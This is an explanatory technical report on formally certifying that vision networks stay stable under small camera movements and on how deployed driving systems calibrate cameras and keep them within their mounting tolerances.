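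To prove that a classifier gives the same answer for a scene s throughout a range of camera poses (positions and orientations), engineers first define the set of poses, such as every sideways turn between 0° and 5°. They then calculate a set of images certain to contain h(s, c), the picture of the scene from pose c, for every c in the range. Finally, they calculate a set of outputs certain to contain the network's output for each of those images. If every output in that set gives the same class, the proof is complete.

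Both calculated sets may be larger than necessary but must never be too small. Suppose the bounds place the score for "stop sign" between 4 and 7 and every other score below 3. Then the network answers "stop sign" at every pose. If looser bounds place the score between 2 and 7, the proof fails, even if the true score never drops below 4. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the network is unstable or that the bounds are too loose.

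Neural-network verifiers are programs that calculate the bounds on the outputs. Most layers of a network only multiply and add, and a verifier can apply those operations to a whole set of inputs at once. The operations between these layers are harder to handle. They are usually ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the input x to a ReLU can be anywhere from −1 to 3, a verifier can enclose the output between the lines 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The gap between the lines matters little for one ReLU, but the gaps build up over many layers. A complete verifier removes the gap by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. With 50 such ReLUs there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, although a good verifier rules out most of them early.

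Bounding the images a camera could produce from new positions is harder than bounding the network's outputs on those images. The network's operations are fully specified, but an image from a new position depends on depths and hidden surfaces that the original image does not record.

### Why limits on pixel noise fit camera motion badly

Most verification research studies pixel noise instead of changes in camera position. It assumes that each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most a small amount ε, independently of the other pixels, so the set of possible images is a simple box.

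A camera movement changes some pixels by far more than noise does. In the earlier example, a turn of 1° moved the middle of the image by about 17 pixels. If an edge there separates black from white, every pixel it crosses changes by 1, the full range. A noise limit of 8/255, which is already hard for current verifiers to handle, excludes the turned image. Raising the limit to 1 would include it, but also every other image of that size, so no useful proof is possible.

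Calculating a separate range for each pixel helps, but it ignores how the pixels change together. Suppose one pixel brightens while another darkens as the camera turns, so that their values are κ and 1 − κ for κ between 0 and 1, and their sum is always 1. Separate ranges also allow both pixels to be black, which gives a sum of 0. A network that reports an object when the sum exceeds 0.5 is right at every pose, but the separate ranges cannot prove it. If the bounds keep κ as a variable that the two pixels share, the proof is short because κ cancels in the sum, leaving 1.

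### An exact formula for flat scenes

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the software company Safe Intelligence published a method that keeps this connection. It uses the planar homography introduced earlier, so it applies to flat subjects such as traffic signs, road markings and runways.

Let **X** be a point on the plane, in the coordinates of the original camera. The plane's equation is nᵀ**X** + d = 0, so −nᵀ**X**/d equals 1. The camera's movement gives the point the new coordinates R**X** + t. Multiplying t by 1 in the form −nᵀ**X**/d turns this into (R − t nᵀ/d) **X**. With the intrinsics K, the mapping between the two images is

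H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

For a known plane, H depends only on the pose, and H⁻¹ maps each pixel of the new image to the point in the original image that its brightness comes from. If a level camera 1.5 m above a flat road rises by Δ metres, a road marking r rows below the horizon in the new image was r × 1.5 / (1.5 + Δ) rows below it before. At Δ = 0.3, row 60 comes from row 50, as in the earlier tyre example. The formula also covers every rise between 0 and 0.3 m, so a verifier can work with all of them at once.

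Let G(κ) be the brightness of one pixel at pose κ. The curve can be complicated. In the researchers' example of a stop sign, one pixel goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10°. Their method encloses the curve between straight lines, normally two below it and two above:

max(a₁κ + b₁, a₂κ + b₂) ≤ G(κ) ≤ min(a₃κ + b₃, a₄κ + b₄).

These bounds are piecewise linear. Since every pixel's bounds depend on the same κ, the verifier keeps much of the information about how pixels change together.

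To find the lines, the method samples the curve at several poses and fits trial lines to the samples. A trial line may still cross the curve between two samples, so the method calculates an upper limit on how far it crosses and shifts the line by that amount.

### The Lipschitz step

Calculating that limit requires a bound on how steep a function can be, known as a Lipschitz constant. If a function has the values G₁ and G₂ at the ends of an interval of width w, and its slope never exceeds L, it cannot rise above

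(G₁ + G₂)/2 + L w/2

anywhere in the interval. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 at one end of an interval of 0.1° and 0.3 at the other, and its slope is at most 2 per degree. The ceiling is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The brightness could reach it only by rising as steeply as possible for the first 0.075° and then falling as steeply as possible.

If the ceiling is too far above the highest value found so far, the method halves the interval and repeats the calculation. Durand and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 in their benchmark tests, so a ceiling of 0.35 is too far above a highest value of 0.3. Suppose the brightness in the middle is 0.27. The ceilings for the two halves are then 0.285 and 0.335. The first is below 0.31, so the method discards that half and divides the second again. When every piece has a ceiling of at most 0.31, the brightness cannot exceed 0.31 at any angle in the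 interval, sampled or not. The method applies this calculation to the difference between the trial line and the curve.

The slope limit depends on the homography and the photograph. If the point in the photograph that supplies a pixel's brightness moves by 17 pixels per degree, and neighbouring pixels in the photograph differ by at most 0.1, the brightness changes by at most about 1.7 per degree. Along a sharp edge between black and white, the limit is ten times as high, so the method needs much shorter intervals.

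### What the homography method has certified

The closest earlier method, published by Batten and colleagues in 2024, handles only changes such as rotating or shearing a flat picture. Durand and colleagues therefore used rotations in the image plane to compare the speed of the two methods and the tightness of their bounds. For rotations of up to 5°, their method took 7 seconds instead of 88 for an image of a handwritten digit, and 99 seconds instead of 910 for a small colour photograph. The difference in time was smaller at 20°, where the photograph took 531 seconds instead of 891. The area between the bounds shrank by about 1 per cent or less at 5° and by 6 to 7 per cent at 20°. These figures do not measure performance on true changes of perspective.

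The researchers then tested classifiers from a verification benchmark on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images for which they proved that the network's answer stays correct throughout the range.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
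| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Results were best for roll and sideways movement, on both digits and photographs. Under the method's assumptions, these movements only rotate or shear the picture, and similar changes are common in training data. The other movements can change perspective or scale. The figures in metres and degrees are more useful for comparing movements than for predicting how a network would do with a real camera, because Durand and colleagues had to estimate focal lengths that gave movements of a reasonable size. The method also treats the scene in each photograph as flat, even if it shows an animal or a car.

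The zeros for traffic signs don't establish that a small camera movement changes the networks' answers in every case. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign cases. When it does find an image within the bounds that changes the answer, it may be an image that no camera pose can produce, because the bounds enclose more than the true images. Durand and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of weakness, which is plausible because these networks are also weak against ordinary pixel noise. To confirm a particular failure, a tester would have to find a pose whose actual image changes the answer.

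Wider ranges are much harder to certify. For yaw, the share of certified digits fell from 76 per cent at 1° to 25 per cent at 5° and zero at 10°. Splitting a wide range into narrow ones and certifying each separately can recover some of the loss, but it takes more computation.

Turning the camera also brings in part of the scene that the original photograph did not record, so the method has to fill the gap at the edge with invented pixels. For small photographs and turns of up to 2.5°, the choice of pixels noticeably affected the result. The method proved invariance for 34 per cent of images when it filled the gap with black, and for 42 per cent when it used a reflection of the existing picture.

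Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16 per cent of test images for camera translations of up to 10 cm and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, so better training might raise these figures. But runways are among the subjects that suit the method best, and a 1° change in the aircraft's attitude is ordinary on a real approach.

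### Camera-motion smoothing

Hanjiang Hu and colleagues had used a different method, smoothing, in the 2022 paper *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. Smoothing builds a new classifier, which runs the original network on many images of the same scene from slightly different camera positions and returns the most common answer. This avoids having to bound the network layer by layer.

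In the standard form of smoothing, the random offsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p among such images. If the true camera moves by δ, the bell curve moves with it, and the probability of that class can fall at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As long as this is above one half, the same class wins the vote. The answer is therefore safe for every movement smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p), whatever the network looks like inside.

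The value of p has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose σ is 2 cm and the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 images. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and the vote is stable for movements of up to 4.9 cm. If 10,000 images all gave the same answer, the range would grow only to 6.4 cm. The confidence level applies to the estimate of p. If that estimate is valid, the result covers every offset in the range, unlike a test that checks only a sample of offsets.

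The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network's answer for one image. Producing the images also requires a 3D model of the scene, and Durand and colleagues note that Hu's group needs a point cloud, a dense set of measured points in space. A laboratory can scan a room in advance, but a car would have to build a model of a street it is seeing for the first time, and the guarantee would not cover errors in that model.

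### MetaRoom

Hu and colleagues also supplied MetaRoom, a camera-motion task, for the annual competition between neural-network verifiers, which included it in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its networks as having four or six convolutional layers. The networks sort pictures of indoor objects into 20 classes, and each picture is only 32 by 56 pixels.

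The camera moves along or turns about only one axis at a time. The limits on each pixel come from projecting a dense point cloud of the room into the camera at poses throughout the range and recording the pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier receives these limits and has to prove that the class stays the same or find an image within them that changes it. The competition therefore tests only the last step of a proof, because the images are already bounded when the verifier starts.

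The ranges are tiny, with examples in the competition report of 0.00001 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025°. Even at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 0.00025° shifts the middle of an image by less than 0.005 pixels. Covering all turns between −1° and 1° would take 4,000 such ranges, each with its own pixel limits. Covering every combination of two such angles would take 16 million.

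Setting separate limits for each pixel probably contributes to such small ranges, because it discards the connection between pixels that the homography method keeps. The homography method handles ranges thousands of times as wide, but only for flat subjects, whereas MetaRoom's point clouds represent real three-dimensional rooms.

### Certifying where the camera is

It is easier to prove where the camera could have been, given an image of an object whose exact shape is known. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate a set of poses that is certain to contain the true one, without using a neural network to estimate the pose.

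The method uses an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well, and reduces its output to black and white pixels. Before operation, a program divides all plausible poses into boxes and calculates, for each box, every pixel that the target could cover from any pose inside it. When a real image arrives, the program discards each box whose poses could not produce the pixels that are on. It then uses the target's corners to cut down the remaining boxes, because if a corner must lie within a small group of pixels, only some of the poses in a box can have put it there.

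In a simulated landing, the researchers tried three kinds of runway marking and 100 random poses. For the letter R, the preparation took about half an hour and divided the pose space into 3,966 boxes. Each new image narrowed these to an average of 28.5 boxes, and cutting those down left 0.30 per cent of the original volume of possible poses. The whole calculation took about 2 seconds. The researchers also tested 138 real images of a road sign for slow vehicles, with noise across the picture. With simple noise removal, the calculation took about 2 seconds and left 1.17 per cent of the volume. Without it, the calculation took 3.4 seconds and left 5.54 per cent. The calculated set contained the true pose in every simulated and real test.

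The percentages make the estimates look more precise than they are because they measure volume in six dimensions. If the real-world set had shrunk equally in every dimension to 1.17 per cent of the original volume, it would still have 48 per cent of the original width in each. The original range was 1 m wide in each direction, so the camera's position would be uncertain over a range of almost half a metre in each direction. The set may actually have shrunk much more in some dimensions than in others.

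The guarantee also requires that the target be clearly visible, that its geometry be known, and that the image contain only one target. Noise may change at most a set number of pixels and must not erase any along the target's edges. For the real images, the researchers set this limit at 1 per cent of all pixels, based on the noise they observed. If dirt or fog breaks one of these conditions, the true pose may lie outside the calculated set.

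The result is a pose relative to the target. To get a camera's extrinsics from this pose, engineers would also need to know where the target is relative to the vehicle.

### Bounding how far a robot's movements can change

The networks in robot policies are usually too large for a verifier to follow from image to movement. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the proof with a statistical bound on how far a small camera offset can change the movements that a policy commands in a given situation. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who trained a world action model to agree across views.)

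Each camera offset changes the three angles by up to 1° each and the three position coordinates by up to 1 mm each, with all values in these ranges equally likely. The team tested a simulated arm that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. For each of 200 starting arrangements, they drew one offset and compared the commanded movements with and without it in 16 fixed situations. The arrangement's score was the largest difference in any part of a movement, excluding the gripper's opening and closing.

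They then sorted the 200 scores and took the 199th, the second largest, as the radius. If a new arrangement and offset come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of 201 places among the old ones, so the probability that it is no larger than the 199th is at least 199/201, or just over 99 per cent. This technique is called conformal prediction, and it can be used for any network without knowing how the scores are distributed.

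The 99 per cent is an average over repeated runs of the whole procedure, each with a new set of 200 calibration draws. In about two runs in five, the radius would cover slightly less than 99 per cent of new cases, and in about one in eleven it would cover less than 98 per cent. In the team's tests with 100 new arrangements, the radii covered 99 or 100 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also trained the policy to make the radius smaller. They kept the large image network fixed and passed its information through only 32 numbers. They placed a small box around those numbers, sized to match the changes that camera offsets had caused in 95 per cent of separate calibration situations. They then used a verifier's method to bound the movements that the small remaining network could produce from anywhere in the box, and training reduced the width of that bound. The table gives the median radius over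 three training runs, in the policy's own units of movement.

| Training | Radius at 99% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.191 |
| Penalty for disagreement between views | 0.201 |
| Training on the worst deviations an attack finds | 0.138 |
| Training on the bound | 0.111 |

The penalty for disagreement did not reduce the radius, although similar penalties helped other policies at much larger camera movements. Training on attacks helped, but one of the three policies trained this way fell below the required success rate of 85 per cent. All three policies trained on the bound met the requirement.

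This method's proof starts from the 32 numbers. There is no proof that every offset in the camera box keeps those numbers within their own box, and the fixed box covered between 76 and 100 per cent of new arrangements in the tests. The proved bound is also loose. Its median width was about 16 times the largest deviation that an attack found inside the same box, and more than 500 times for the other forms of training. The final guarantee therefore rests on the sampled scores.

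The score compares movements in the same situation, so it doesn't limit how far the robot could drift over a whole task as one altered movement leads to the next. The method is also unproven on harder tasks. On ten tasks, with one training run each, the policy reached the 85 per cent success rate on three, compared with one for an ordinary policy trained with varied images.

### What a proof says about other scenes

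Each homography proof covers only one photograph, so the share certified in a test set only estimates the share that could be certified overall. If the method certifies 76 of 100 randomly chosen digits, the share among all such digits is probably between about 66 and 84 per cent.

Combining proof with sampling would still improve on sampling alone. As with the 300 random draws described earlier, proofs for 300 random scenes would show with 95 per cent confidence that the network is unstable in fewer than 1 per cent of such scenes. But each proof would cover the whole pose range, so no narrow band of bad camera positions could go undetected in those 300 scenes.

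A detector can be proved stable and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistake at every pose. With a labelled photograph, the label can be used to check the answer at one pose. If that answer is right and the proof shows it stays the same across the range, it is right at every pose in the range. A car on the road has no labels, so a proof computed during driving could establish only that the detector's current answer does not depend on a small error in the camera's position.

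The proof also depends on the software that produces it. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An answer very close to the boundary between two classes can change with the details of the calculation, according to the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition includes networks with hidden counterexamples, and it awards 10 points for a right answer but deducts 150 for a wrong one.

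### What a full detector would require

For a detector with several cameras, the main thing missing is a way to bound how images of a three-dimensional scene change when the cameras move. When a camera moves sideways, the edge of a nearby car shifts against the background, and a pixel can jump from the colour of the car to the colour of a wall. The Lipschitz step needs a finite limit on how fast pixel values change with camera position, and no such limit exists at a jump. A proof would have to locate every jump in advance or use looser bounds around it. It would also need either limits on the depth and appearance of surfaces that the original cameras did not capture, or a complete model of the scene.

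The number of pose ranges to check also grows quickly with the number of extrinsics. Six independent cameras have 36 extrinsics, and halving the range of each one once divides the space of poses into 2³⁶ pieces, or about 69 billion. If the cameras move only as a group, as when the car body tilts on its suspension, six numbers describe the movement and halving each range gives 64 pieces. A realistic proof would probably start with such shared movements and allow only very small independent ones.

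The six colour images of 1,280 by 720 pixels contain 16.6 million values, about 3,000 times as many as one picture in MetaRoom, the competition's camera-motion task. Size alone does not rule out a proof. The competition includes a classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel, whereas a camera movement can change nearly all of them. The competition's object detector is closer in purpose but much smaller. It receives one image of 52 by 52 pixels, and its original image network has been replaced by a much smaller one to make verification easier.

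A detector also needs a more detailed definition of success than a classifier. The competition's detection task requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object under pixel noise. A driving system would need to keep detecting every relevant object, locate each one in the ego frame to within a set tolerance of its original position, and report no false obstacle in the car's path. If the network receives the extrinsics as input, the proof has to state whether they are updated when the camera moves or keep their old values. If a knock moves the camera and nobody notices, the extrinsics stay the same, and the network receives a correct image with the wrong calibration.

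Training a network so that a verifier can handle it has so far made it much less accurate. The competition report gives figures for classifiers of small photographs trained with current methods. One network, trained for pixel noise of up to 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and a leading verifier could certify 66.0 per cent against that noise. For a network of the same design trained for noise of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Both noise limits are far smaller than the change a 1° turn makes to a pixel on a sharp edge.

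## How do deployed systems keep the camera within the range they can handle?

Developers of deployed systems mostly control the camera's position rather than rely on the model to accept any position. They fix the camera close to a design position, measure where it is, and restrict the system when that measurement is missing. The remaining range can be small enough to test thoroughly. If a mount holds each of the camera's three angles within 1° of the design value instead of 10°, a grid of test angles with the same spacing needs about a thousandth as many points.

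### A moved camera and a wrong calibration

Calibration means measuring a camera's intrinsics and extrinsics. Suppose a camera moves from c₀ to c′, and let h(s, c′) be the image of scene s from the new position. If engineers measure the new position and supply it, the model computes F(h(s, c′), c′), using the correct position and an image that may be unfamiliar. If a knock moves the camera and nobody notices, the model computes F(h(s, c′), c₀), using the same image with the wrong position. Recalibrating corrects the position but doesn't make the image more familiar. In one experiment by Klinghoffer and colleagues, a network trained with very little variation in extrinsics performed worse when given the correct extrinsics than when given the old ones.

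A calibration error also affects a detector that handles the new image perfectly. If a camera has turned sideways by 0.5° without anyone noticing, the system misjudges the direction of every object by 0.5°. An object 50 m away is then out of place by

50 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.44 m.

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this error uses up about half of that. At 100 m the error is 0.87 m, so a car in the next lane can appear to touch the lane line.

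An error in pitch can have a much larger effect if the detector judges distance from the point where an object meets the road. With the camera from the earlier tyre example, 1.5 m above the road, an unnoticed tilt of 0.5° makes a car 50 m away seem 39 m away if the tilt is upward and 71 m away if it is downward.

Errors in the camera's position vary more in their effects. If the camera is 5 cm further to the side than recorded, the system misplaces every object by 5 cm, whatever its distance. If the camera is 5 cm higher than recorded, the ground rule puts the car at 48.4 m, which is 1.6 m too close.

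### What wrong extrinsics do to a detector

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, measured the effect of wrong extrinsics on BEVFormer, one of the detectors in the earlier tests. BEVFormer projects its map cells into the image and looks up features at those points, so wrong extrinsics make it collect features from the wrong place.

The researchers used real images from nuScenes and changed only the extrinsics supplied to the detector. For each test sample, they drew a new error of up to 15° about each axis and up to 10 cm along it. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the score is mAP, and the other half measures the accuracy of position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The detector CAPE depends less on precise extrinsics, and NCGR is the researchers' remedy for BEVFormer.

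| Cameras with wrong extrinsics, out of six | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| One | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.482 |
| Two | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.479 |
| Five | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.397 |

NDS understates how many objects BEVFormer lost. With one wrong camera, its mAP fell by a quarter, from 0.417 to 0.314. With five, the published NDS and error figures imply an mAP of about 0.11. The results also depend on which cameras are wrong, and each row of the table covers only one fixed choice. CAPE, for example, scored slightly higher with four wrong cameras than with three.

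These errors are much larger than a loose bracket would normally cause. The average error about each axis is 7.5°, and a yaw error of that size misplaces an object 50 m away by 6.6 m. The errors also change from one sample to the next, while a bent bracket produces the same error every time. BEVFormer combines its current map with earlier ones, so a changing error may disturb it in ways that a constant error would not. The test used the original images, so it leaves out the unfamiliar view that a real knock would also produce.

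NCGR shifts each calculated image point by a learned amount, up to a tenth of the image's width or height. During training, the network processes the same images with correct and with wrong extrinsics, and a penalty pushes the map produced with wrong extrinsics towards the one produced with correct extrinsics. When Pan and colleagues switched off the shifts in the trained network, its NDS with wrong extrinsics for five cameras fell from 0.397 to 0.343, still well above BEVFormer's 0.280. The standard BEVFormer was not trained on wrong extrinsics, so part of NCGR's advantage probably comes from its training on them rather than from the shifts.

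*RECO* (2026) tests how lasting errors affect detectors for roadside cameras. The researchers trained the detectors with random errors centred on zero, then tested them on errors with a constant bias. A yaw bias to the left did about as much harm as one to the right, but the effect of a height bias depended on its direction, which the researchers attribute to its effect on apparent size and depth. Using the same height tolerance in both directions may therefore be safe in one and too generous in the other, so testers need to check both.

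### Factory and workshop calibration

Some of the error in a camera's position arises inside its housing. Luxonis, which makes cameras for robots, explains that manufacturing tolerances put the sensors slightly out of line with the housing, so it measures this offset for each device at the factory. A robot builder who knows where the housing is can then work out where the sensors are. The measurement stays valid only while the parts don't move, so Luxonis' *OAK Design Guide* calls for rigid camera modules and rigid mounting.

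The builder still has to find out how the housing sits on the machine, and the simplest way is to measure it by hand. In Sabanto's *visual camera calibration*, a set of instructions for cameras on tractors, the installer sets each angle with a digital angle finder, tightens the bolts, measures again and types the result into the system. This needs no software to recognise a wrong angle, but the installer can make mistakes. Yaw is positive towards the tractor's nose and negative towards the rear, so if an installer entered the example's 25° yaw with the wrong sign, the recorded yaw would be off by 50°.

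Carmakers combine a workshop check with calibration on the road. Tesla's *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot* requires technicians to clear the stored calibration whenever an external camera's position has changed, because the old values could make Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, behave in unwanted ways. The rule applies whenever a technician removes and refits a camera, for example while replacing a windscreen.

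Some cameras also need their pitch checked. Tesla's *Camera* (2025), a page of the service manual, describes the procedure for the forward-facing camera. A technician parks the car on a flat surface, places a board in front of the bumper and sticks tape to the board with the tape's top edge 146 cm above the ground. The car's screen shows the camera's picture with a blue line that should line up with the top of the tape. The camera passes if the blue line lies between two green ones. If it doesn't, the technician removes the rear-view mirror and turns an adjustment screw, which changes the pitch by 0.5° to 1.5° per full turn.

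The check's accuracy depends on its set-up. If the camera is 2 m behind the board, a tape stuck 1 cm too high or too low shifts the reference by about 0.3°. The manual therefore tells technicians to remove any old tape and measure again. It also warns that the procedure is meant for the factory suspension, and that parts which change the car's ride height may require a different tape height. These parts don't change the camera's extrinsics, which are defined relative to the car, but they do change the camera's height above the road, which may affect distance estimates.

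The owner then has to drive the car manually for up to 100 miles (160 km) while the cameras calibrate themselves. Until calibration establishes where the cameras are, Autopilot features are unavailable and the car displays a message that it needs manual driving. Tesla shows the pass band only as two lines on a screen, without giving its width in degrees, and neither document describes what the car does if a camera moves between services.

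### Measuring the camera's angles on the road

A car can find some of its camera's angles from its own movement. When it drives straight ahead, the direction of travel is the car's forward axis. Software can estimate the camera's movement by comparing successive images. Let t_X, t_Y and t_Z be this movement to the right, downwards and forwards in the camera's own coordinates. For small angles,

turn to the left = arctan(t_X / t_Z),  tilt upwards = arctan(t_Y / t_Z).

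If the camera points 0.5° to the left, the car seems to drift 8.7 cm to the right for every 10 m it travels.

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, calibrates itself from estimates of this kind. According to *selfdrive.locationd package* in its documentation, the calibration process receives the camera's estimated translation and rotation along with their uncertainty. Judging by the names of its tests, it rejects measurements taken at low speed, when the speed is uncertain, or while the car is turning. Turning matters because the camera no longer moves along the car's forward axis. In a bend with a radius of 100 m, a camera 1.5 m ahead of the rear axle moves at about 0.9° to that axis.

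This method cannot measure roll, because rolling the camera about the direction of travel does not change where that direction appears in the image. The openpilot software assumes that roll is zero and does not correct the image for it. For traffic ahead, the resulting error is fairly small. In the earlier example of a camera 1.5 m high, 1° of roll changes the estimated distance of a car in the next lane, 50 m ahead, by about 2 m. A pitch error of 1° would put the same car at 32 m or 120 m, depending on the direction of the error.

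The system also can't work out where on the car the camera is from the direction of travel, because every part of a car driving straight moves in the same direction. The installer therefore has to position the camera correctly. The setup guide for *comma four*, the device that runs openpilot, tells owners to mount it high on the windscreen and centred horizontally, or the car will not centre itself properly in its lane. *comma support* lists incorrect mounting among the conditions that can stop lane centring and adaptive cruise control from working as intended.

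The same measurements can reveal whether the camera moves later. *selfdrive.locationd package* includes a test for an automatic reset of the calibration. Single estimates are noisy, so any such monitor must average many of them, which delays detection. Suppose it averages over the last ten minutes of usable driving and raises an alarm when the average has moved by 0.5°. If a knock turns the camera by 2°, the alarm comes after two and a half minutes of usable driving. If the bracket slips by only 0.4°, the alarm never comes. A shorter average reacts sooner but produces more false alarms.

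A second sensor provides an independent check. If the car has a LiDAR, software can search for the camera position and angle at which the LiDAR's points line up with the image. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) trains a network to do this. In its hardest test on the KITTI driving dataset, the initial estimate of the camera's position and angle relative to the LiDAR was wrong by up to 50 cm and 10°. The network met one of the researchers' two success criteria in 88 per cent of cases, but the other in only 41 per cent. That might help a workshop find a starting point, but a car that recalibrated itself this way would also need a reliable way to detect failed attempts. Because the method compares the two sensors with each other, it also takes further evidence to establish which one has moved when they disagree.

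One component of NCGR uses each camera's image features, without LiDAR, to predict how wrong that camera's extrinsics are, but it cannot identify a particular camera as miscalibrated. In training, the researchers altered only the extrinsics, not the images, so the images contain no trace of the error. At best, the component can learn roughly how large the errors were on average, and Pan and colleagues accept that their training data shape this value. The prediction controls how strongly the network shifts its image points, so it can still set a useful general level of correction.

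### Moving the system to another vehicle

Keeping the camera near its design position works for one vehicle type at a time. A new type has a new design position, and engineers need to know how the model performs there before they can set a tolerance around it.

NVIDIA's *Using Synthetic Data to Address Novel Viewpoints for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes how the company measures the effect of camera position on detection. Engineers simulate the test car and its cameras, then drive the simulated car repeatedly through the same scenario while varying the height, pitch and mounting position of the camera rig. For each arrangement, they compare the network's detections with the simulator's exact labels. Detection was less accurate at camera positions that differed significantly from those in the training data. The company gives no accuracy figures and no limit beyond which a network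 needs retraining. Where accuracy is too low, it proposes adding synthesised views to the training data.

*NVAutoNet* (Pham, Maghoumi and colleagues, 2023) presents a network for cars with eight cameras, which takes the cameras' calibration as an input. The paper gives some figures for a real move between vehicle types. It describes the network as robust to variations in mounting "within some tolerances", but does not say how many degrees or centimetres those are.

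NVAutoNet uses the calibration to calculate the curve that each image column traces on the bird's-eye-view (BEV) map. A small network then distributes the column's features over a series of distances along that curve. The calibration therefore determines an object's direction, while the network learns how the rows of a column relate to distance. In the published design, the network receives only the image features, not the camera's height or pitch. It can therefore apply the relation it learned on cars to a vehicle with higher cameras, where that relation is wrong.

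The researchers tested this on a truck with lenses similar to the car's but very different camera positions. They counted a detection as correct only if its estimated distance was within 10 per cent of the true value and its estimated direction within 2°.

| Training data | mAP on the truck |
|---|---|
| 850,000 car scenes | 0.168 |
| 50,000 truck scenes | 0.146 |
| 150,000 truck scenes | 0.210 |
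| Car scenes, then 50,000 truck scenes | 0.286 |
| Car scenes, then 150,000 truck scenes | 0.300 |

The car model did better on the truck than a model trained from scratch on 50,000 truck scenes, so a lot of what it had learned transferred. But further training on those 50,000 scenes raised its score by 70 per cent, even though it already had the truck's calibration. Pham and colleagues present this as evidence that the design scales to new vehicles, since the model did nearly as well with a third of the truck data as with all of it. This reduces the data needed, but adapting the model still takes a separate round of recording, labelling and training, and produces a version for trucks rather than one that serves both vehicles.

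The scoring rule also shows why each vehicle needs its own calibration tolerance. At 100 m, a direction error of 2° shifts an object's estimated position by 3.5 m, about the width of a lane. A calibration error of 0.5° could therefore leave the mAP almost unchanged while shifting the estimated position of a car at that distance by 0.87 m. Engineers have to base the mounting tolerance on the position error that the driving software can accept, rather than on the point where the detection score starts to fall.

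A tolerance is also a safeguard only if it is narrower than the range in which the model works. Retraining the model can change that range, even on a vehicle that has been on sale for years. Outsiders cannot use these documents to compare the tolerance with the working range for the Tesla or NVIDIA systems, because Tesla's documents do not give the range of accepted camera angles in degrees and NVIDIA's do not give the model's working range.
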